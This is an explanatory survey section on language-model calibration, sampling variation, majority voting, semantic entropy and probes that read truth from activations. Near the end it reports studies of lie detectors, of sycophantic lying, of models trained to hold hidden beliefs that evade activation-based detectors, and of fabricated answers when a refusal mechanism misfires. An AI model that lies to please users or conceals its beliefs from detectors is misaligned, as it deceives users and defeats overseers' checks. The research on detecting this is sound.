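Comparisons of base and post-trained models seldom show which step of post-training caused the differences between them. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which tests models on forecasting, notes that Meta's post-training of its Llama models combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and format changes, and that Meta does not release the intermediate versions. It also found that the effect of post-training on forecasts varied with model size, so a result from a small open model may not hold for a large one.

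There is little evidence of any kind about the strongest models of 2026. Their developers don't publish calibration results, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found, and outsiders can't access the base versions. In a small October study of stated confidence, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident: it was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with 64% confidence, Grok 4.5 was right 35% of the time with 73% confidence, and DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with 88% confidence.

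These numbers come from three pieces of text and an unusual task, so they don't show how well calibrated the models are in general. They do suggest that current post-training doesn't inevitably produce overconfidence, and that a stated confidence of 80% may not imply the same accuracy in two leading assistants. Lee also found that in five of the six models, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers.

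### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

If sharpening has made a model's probabilities too extreme, the obvious repair is to flatten them again. Temperature scaling does this after training. A model computes a score *z* for each option before turning the scores into probabilities, and the method divides every score by the same number τ:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

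A τ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a τ below 1 sharpens them. Developers choose τ by minimising cross-entropy on a set of questions with known answers, which reintroduces a proper loss. Changing τ doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's top answer and accuracy stay the same.

In the example at the start of this section, reward training moved a calibrated 60% to 92%, and a τ of 5.9 moves it back to 60%. Suppose that before this training, the model also had a group of questions on which it gave its preferred answer 95% and was right 95% of the time. The reward gap there is 0.9, so the same training raises its confidence to 99.999%, and the same τ lowers it to 88%. The model is now underconfident on questions it usually gets right, because a single τ can't undo sharpening that differs from question to question.

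Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested the repair by fitting τ on 3,000 questions, then applying it to 2,000 others from the same three sources and to 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in the fitting. The table gives the ECE before and after scaling.

| Model | Same sources | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
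| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

Scaling removed between two fifths and three fifths of the error on familiar kinds of question. On the new set, it worked about as well or better for two models and did little for the other two. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, regard this dependence on the dataset as the method's main weakness, since a general assistant would need a different τ for each kind of question. The results here are more mixed, but a developer can't know in advance which models it will still work well for on new kinds of question.

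A short round of supervised fine-tuning on the same 3,000 questions did better on familiar questions, with calibration errors between 0.024 and 0.065. Accuracy also rose slightly. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning clearly beat temperature scaling for OLMo 2 and Mistral, roughly tied for Tulu, and did worse for Vicuna.

Temperature scaling also does little for discrimination, just as no conversion table could turn Model B into Model A in the 100-question example. With two answer options, it doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence, and with more options it can change the ranking only slightly. After DPO lowers a model's AUROC from 0.806 to 0.785, the model needs more training or another source of confidence to recover the difference.

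Chat users can't apply the method, because it requires the option scores and a set of questions with known answers. Raising the temperature in an app's settings is not a substitute, because it only makes the choice of words more random.

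## Why do repeated answers differ, and is agreement a sign of truth?

Most of the variation between a chatbot's answers to the same question is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. Some comes from the servers that run the model, and some from training, which can make a model's answers depend on the wording of the question. Developers also use the variation by running a model several times on one question and treating agreement among its answers as a sign that the answer is right.

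### Temperature and nucleus sampling

At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a question has only three likely answers, the single tokens A, B and C, with scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 5, 3 and 2, so the probabilities are about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

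Temperature divides the scores before this step. Temperature scaling uses the same division to correct a reported confidence, but here it changes which answer the user gets. At a temperature of 0.5 every score doubles, which squares the exponentials 5, 3 and 2 to give 25, 9 and 4. The probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At a temperature of 2 the exponentials become their square roots, and the probabilities move closer together. Dividing by 0 is impossible, so software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

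Nucleus (top-p) sampling drops unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.8, it keeps A and B, rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, and never produces C.

The next table is for a calibrated model, which means that over many questions like this one, A is right 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

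| Temperature | A | B | C | Two runs agree | Answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% | 35% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 85% | 48% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises agreement from 38% to 100%, but accuracy only from 38% to 50%. Accuracy rises because the model always gives its most likely answer, so it can't exceed the rate at which that answer is right. If A is a popular myth and B is the truth, lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate. It gives the right answer 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 0.5 and never at 0.

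A low temperature also hides the model's uncertainty. Someone who asks ten times at a temperature of 1 will see about five As, three Bs and two Cs, which reflects that uncertainty fairly well. At 0 they will see ten As, although the model's scores are the same. This is why Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 to measure semantic confidence, which they found to be well calibrated in base models.

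### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

The same question often produces different texts even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

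The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the addition is done first and 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. If the order never changed, rounding alone would still produce the same text every time. But a server processes many people's requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums. The scores the model gives to possible next tokens therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer builds on the new token.

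Thinking Machines Lab shows that the calculations a language model needs for its answers give identical results each time if the batch is the same. The unpredictable order in which the parallel processors in a graphics chip (GPU) finish, once a common explanation, therefore isn't why repeated answers differ.

The fix is to rewrite these calculations so that the order of additions doesn't depend on the batch. After this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. A test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, have since built on this work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of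 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the GPUs also matter, and that reasoning models are affected most, since a rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of thought and the result.

Repeatable output is useful for research and for finding software faults, but repeatability has little to do with whether the output is true. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace were right, because Queens is part of New York City. If a server at temperature 0 gives two conflicting answers, the user learns that the model was close to a tie between them, whereas with a perfectly repeatable server the user would see only one of them.

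### Sensitivity to wording and option order

Other inconsistencies come from what the model has learned, so they would remain even on a repeatable server. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models with deterministic decoding, and they still often changed their answers when the wording changed.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and tried 30 rewordings, several versions of the instructions and five decoding settings. Some questions got a right answer at least once, but typically in only 17% of the rewordings for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. The rewordings gave no hints, and on average they did not change the probability of the right answer, either for questions a model sometimes got right or for those it never did.

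So a user who rephrases a question once will usually get another wrong answer, even when the model can produce the right one. Kim and colleagues treat one right answer as evidence that the model has the knowledge. I think this is too generous for questions with few plausible answers, because a model that is guessing will sometimes be right at least once in 30 attempts. The researchers also sorted errors into fixable and unfixable. The sorting was fairly stable after about ten rewordings, but more rewordings could always show that an error they called unfixable is fixable.

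The order of the options affects how models answer multiple-choice questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) took 48 graduate-level science questions with four options each from GPQA Diamond and shuffled the options twice. For each order, Ding drew 50 answers from GPT-4.1 and 50 from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and kept each model's most common answer. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though with so few questions these drops could partly be chance. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4.1-mini kept the same answer across all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, about 15% of the time instead of 25%, whatever it contained.

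### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described a failure they named the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often can't answer a question that starts from B. Suppose the only sentence about a fictional composer is "Ilse Varga wrote the opera *The Salt Road*". Training on it makes the title more probable after the name, but the next-token loss doesn't make the name more probable after the title, because the title never came first. A user may then get the right answer to "What did Ilse Varga write?" but an invented name for "Who wrote *The Salt Road*?".

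*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, reports near-zero accuracy on the reversed facts. It attributes the failure to the parameters, where strengthening the link from A to B need not strengthen the link from B to A. The effect is easy to miss with famous facts because people write about them in both directions.

Later work has found remedies but has not eliminated the problem. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists it as a basic failure and describes ways to change the training data, such as adding reversed versions of each fact or rearranging the parts of sentences. Another approach is to use masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of only the next one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains why this helps. The paper also warns that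 swapping A and B does not always give a valid test. "A whale is a mammal" doesn't imply that a mammal is a whale, so a model would be wrong to accept the reversed sentence.

### When a model checks its own answer

A model can also give an answer and then reject that answer when asked if it is correct. Researchers often test for this by showing the model its own answer and reading the probability it gives to the word "True".

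The probability a model gives to "True" when it checks its own answer is a weak guide to correctness. Ding asked GPT-4.1-mini to check its most common answer to each of 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation between the probability of "True" and correctness was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the share of samples that agreed, though 50 questions are too few to tell reliably whether the two differ. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, ran the same kind of check on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC for detecting errors that varied between samples was between 0.67 and 0.85. At that level, any rule for rejecting answers by this probability will reject some correct ones.

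Models probably keep bad answers more often than they reject good ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. When a model reasons through a question again, it also seldom changes its first conclusion. Changing an answer because a user objects is a separate problem.

### Majority voting

Majority voting was one of the first methods to use variation between samples to improve accuracy. Google researchers introduced it in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The method samples several complete solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it.

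Voting can beat greedy decoding because a model may reach the same answer in several ways. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the answer 12, each with a probability of 20%, and one leads to 15, with a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding will probably follow the most likely line and answer 15, but most samples will answer 12.

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose 60% of samples reach the right answer and 40% reach the same wrong one. A single sample is right 60% of the time, a vote among 5 samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. If only 40% of samples reach the right answer and 60% reach the same wrong one, accuracy falls from 40% with one sample to 32% with 5 and 15% with 25.

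*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting makes a right answer less likely. It used 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models without special training in reasoning. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because a smaller number of questions improved a great deal.

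The first pair of figures makes the harm look worse than it is, because a question counts as harmed even if the model would have answered it correctly only 3% of the time and voting reduces this to zero. But the largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points, and Bahuguna could not find a way to predict which questions to leave out without much computation. Llama's answers were right only 29% of the time in the group with the highest agreement, less often than in the group with the lowest.

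Reasoning models do much better on average, but a vote can still only pick an answer that appears in the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions. The majority among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so in the rest even a perfect judge of the samples could not have picked it.

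Ma and Zhang also tried to correct the vote by having the same model write eight new solutions, but these hardly ever changed the result. Asking it to write eight programs and running them worked better. Replacing the voted answer only when at least six programs agreed on a different one corrected about 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A stronger model also improved the weaker one's answers, but using the stronger model alone was at least as good.

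*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared plain voting with seven schemes that give more weight to samples in which the model is more confident. None of the schemes was reliably better than plain voting across 280 combinations of scheme, model and question set, which covered eight open models and five sets of questions. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

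Agreement is more useful for reducing the number of samples than for showing that an answer is correct. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers converge. It used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50 and made the same number of errors.

### Semantic entropy

Agreement can also work as a warning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature, proposed a measure of how widely the meanings of a model's answers are spread. As with semantic confidence, the software groups sampled answers by meaning, but it then computes

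$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where *p_c* is the share of the model's answers that fall in group *c*. Two answers belong to one group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The result is 0 if all answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France ten times, with "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" twice. Entropy over the exact wordings is

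$$-(0.5\log 0.5 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.2\log 0.2) = 1.03$$

but all ten answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is 0. Now suppose the model names one function of an obscure protein five times, a different one three times and a third one twice. The entropy over wordings is 1.03 again, and so is the semantic entropy. Only the second measure can tell the two questions apart. It depends on temperature, though. If each function is a one-token answer, the expected semantic entropy falls from 1.03 to about 0.85 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0 at a temperature of 0.

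Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five question sets with LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, 30 combinations in all, sampling ten answers per question. Its average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. They also applied the method to short biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, the method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

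The method takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, according to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a summary from the same Oxford group. Grouping answers by meaning also takes judgement. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes in full and sometimes only as a year, the software counted these as two meanings and raised a false alarm.

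An AUROC of 0.79 is a clear improvement, but removing most errors would still mean withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

The models in the Nature study are now old, and newer assistants express doubt more often, which complicates the comparison. Kim and colleagues retested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detectors gave lower scores to errors the model stated with confidence than to answers in which it openly expressed doubt, for which a user hardly needs a detector.

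Researchers use the word "confabulation" in different senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it to mean an arbitrary error that changes from sample to sample, while Kim and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, use it to mean an error that no rewording or decoding setting will fix.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy, like the two-answer check, misses errors that a model makes every time, as Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024).

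Tan and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are on trivia and science questions, using nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

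As models improve, a unanimous answer becomes better evidence of truth, but a larger share of the remaining errors is unanimous. Suppose a small model gives the same right answer every time to 50 of 100 questions and the same wrong answer every time to 10. Its answers to the other 40 vary, and half are wrong. A larger model always gives the same right answer to 70 questions and the same wrong answer to 10. Its answers to the other 20 vary, and again half are wrong. The larger model's unanimous answers are right 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the smaller model. But agreement checks can't detect 10 of the larger model's 20 errors, compared with 10 of the smaller model's 30.

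Semantic entropy detected errors that varied with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. This drop follows largely from the definition, because errors that never vary have an entropy near zero, at least as low as that of right answers. The other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because they don't rely on agreement. The AUROC of the "True" check, for example, fell to between 0.53 and 0.75.

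The low sampling temperature probably inflates the number of self-consistent errors. If a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10%, 15 samples at a temperature of 1 will all be the same 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, they will all be the same 83% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted might therefore not have been self-consistent at a higher temperature.

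Ding's main study sampled at a temperature of 1 and still found many confident errors. In 2026 he analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. He also ran a smaller check on Claude models, with 10 samples for each of 48 questions. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Most common answer right | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
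|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 36% |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and those answers were right 52% of the time, hardly more often than its answers overall. Agreement was a much better sign of correctness for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both families, the largest model gave the most consistent answers but not the most accurate ones.

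These figures need some caution because the course participants wrote their own prompts, a few GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, and newer models now outrank all of these. But the errors were not random. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked.

Common misconceptions are one likely source of consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular myths, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Models can also be confidently wrong when they know the answer. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations of this kind and found that between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

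Step-by-step reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that everything else about the model stayed the same. For each question he computed the chance that two wrong answers match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong samples and *n_a* is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. If four of eight samples are wrong and three of those four agree, *C* is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA.

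Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled, so on the mathematics problems a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. A user of a reasoning model should therefore expect fewer errors, but be less reassured when a wrong-looking answer is repeated.

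Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated each model's probability of giving each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. For five open models, the simulated samples agreed on wrong answers about as much as the real ones. This suggests that a wrong consensus mostly reflects a stable tendency to give one wrong answer, which a larger sample only measures more precisely. For GPT-4.1, the estimated probabilities explained 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different procedure, so the contrast with the open models may not reflect a difference between the models.

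A second model is a better check than repeated answers from the same model, but it is not an independent one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option between 50% and 71% of the time, against 27% to 38% expected from their general preferences among options. An earlier audit of more than 350 models, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite, found that models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

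The two kinds of result are compatible. The 9.6% includes all the questions that the second model got right, while the higher figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers. When two models disagree, that is a good reason to check the answer. When they agree, the answer is more likely to be right, but the increase is smaller than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

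### Decoding methods designed for factual accuracy

Some researchers have tried to change decoding so that it favours true statements. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and a provisional prediction can be read from an early layer as well as the final one. DoLa, a well-known method from 2023, compares these two predictions and favours tokens whose probability rises from the early layer to the final one. The idea is that factual knowledge often enters the prediction in the later layers.

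Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. An early layer gives "Sydney" 50% and "Canberra" 10%, and the final layer gives them 50% and 40%. Greedy decoding picks "Sydney". Decoding that contrasts the two layers picks "Canberra", because its probability grew fourfold while that of "Sydney" stayed the same.

There is little evidence that such methods help the strongest recent models. Outsiders can't apply them to closed models such as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, because the methods require access to a model's layers. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest a further limit, since the methods they tested for reducing hallucinations worked far better on errors that some rewording could fix than on errors that no rewording could. Contrasting layers can bring out a fact that the model stores but fails to use, though there is no reason to expect it to supply a fact the model never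 learned.

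## Can a model tell from its internal state whether it is right?

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its output looks as consistent as when it is right, but its internal state may differ. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers record these activations and look for patterns that accompany correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model often used in these experiments, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 activations per token.

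### Probes and truth directions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers run the model over statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They record one layer's activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole sentence, and fit weights that separate the true statements from the false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

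$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot (h - \mu)\bigr)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, μ is its average over the training statements, *w* is the list of weights, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The model's own parameters don't change. If the weights also work on new statements, researchers call *w* a truth direction, because moving the activations along it raises the estimated probability that the statement is true.

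A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might find a pattern even in a model that has learned nothing. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random parameters. On new statements about animals, these probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes trained on the real model. The probes' success on the real model therefore depends on something it learned in training.

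A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false negation above the true ones. These early probes may detect whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a plain statement true but a negated one false.

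In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues compared two directions, one that reverses when a sentence is negated and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in deeper layers the stable direction explained more.

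Levinstein and Herrmann had already reported the failure on negated statements in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, where they argued that existing probing methods don't reliably detect what a model takes to be true. Bao and colleagues instead attribute the failure to weak models. They trained probes on plain statements in six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did better than chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

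Doing better than chance is a low standard, but the trend with model size is clear. Some of the remaining failures may come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the reversing direction to be as strong as the stable one.

Probes trained on simple statements also work, to a useful degree, on other forms of text. In Llama-3.1-8B they worked on statements joined by "and" and on questions paired with answers. They also worked on statements joined by "or", though less well on three of the six topics. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions and kept only those that a probe scored as more than 50% likely to be true. This filter raised accuracy from 55% to 64% and kept 80% of the answers, which implies that it removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

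Truth directions are less reliable when a model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and arithmetic with up to three operations. On these, probes could separate true from false only in later layers, and they transferred much less well to other tasks.

### Why pretraining might produce a truth direction

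Next-word prediction may reward a model for separating truth from falsehood, though only indirectly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which it calls the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

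They tested the idea with an artificial language. Each text states one fact and then another, for example a country's capital and a politician's nationality. In a share ρ of the texts both answers are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first answer and use the result to predict the second. If there are many possible answers, the check lowers the loss on the second answer by

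$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.69 when half the texts are true, but only 0.056 when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on texts of which 99% were true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training text. Even with so few false texts, a probe could eventually separate true texts from false ones, but only after about 7,500 batches.

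The trained network compares its predicted answer with the answer in the text. When they match, they largely cancel out, leaving an activation vector with a smaller magnitude. The network then rescales every vector to a standard magnitude, which amplifies whatever else the small one contains. This makes its prediction for the next fact more confident.

Llama-3-8B, trained on ordinary text, behaves in part as the hypothesis predicts. The correct last word of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted one layer's activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones, the correct word generally became more probable again, so this direction affects what the model writes.

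The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in 2,913 news articles, two events labelled "certain-false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so the resignation in "The minister did not resign" would count, although the sentence may well be true.

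In the artificial language, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject. Probes of real models may have a similar limit. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief, so a probe may well rate a popular myth as true.

### Role-play and lies

Language models also write as characters who believe false things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling right answers from wrong ones under the same character prompt.

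*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem with sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and ethics, mostly worked across those kinds but failed on sycophantic lies. Training one probe on all the kinds restored good performance, so a general direction exists, but a probe trained on a narrow set may miss it. Post-training moved the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other kinds.

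Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Every detector based on activations or probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A detector that read these models' written reasoning averaged 82% accuracy over lies and honest answers, partly because the method of confirming the beliefs favoured those that appear in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

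A lie detector can at best find a conflict between what a model writes and what it has stored, so it cannot detect an invented birthday if the model never learned the real one.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a mechanism that can stop Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant released in 2024, from inventing an answer when it lacks one. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable idea, and worked out which features strengthen or suppress which others.

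Without the chat format, the model continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

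When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, features tied to Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

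This mechanism can fail because a familiar name can activate the "known answer" features even when the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar, and they prevented a refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher whose name did not activate them. This suggests that users should be most wary of answers about moderately well-known people, whose names may be familiar to the model even when it lacks the detail requested.

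The account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get clear effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the Jordan question. The evidence also comes from a handful of prompts to one model, though experiments on other models have found similar directions for known and unknown names. Directions identified in a base model also controlled refusals in its chat version, so post-training may reuse a distinction learned in pretraining.

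### Do models know more than they express?

Probes can also detect errors in a model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the probes' accuracy depends on which token they read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they work best at "Hartford". The table gives AUROC values for detecting Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on trivia, on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics.

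| Signal | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token score over the response | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Lowest token score within the answer itself | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Model's probability that its answer is "True" | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Those probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question. When Orgad and colleagues applied a probe to a different kind of task, it usually did better than chance but rarely better than the token scores, which need no training. Even this result overstates how well the probes transferred, because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, so an AUROC of 0.2 became 0.8.

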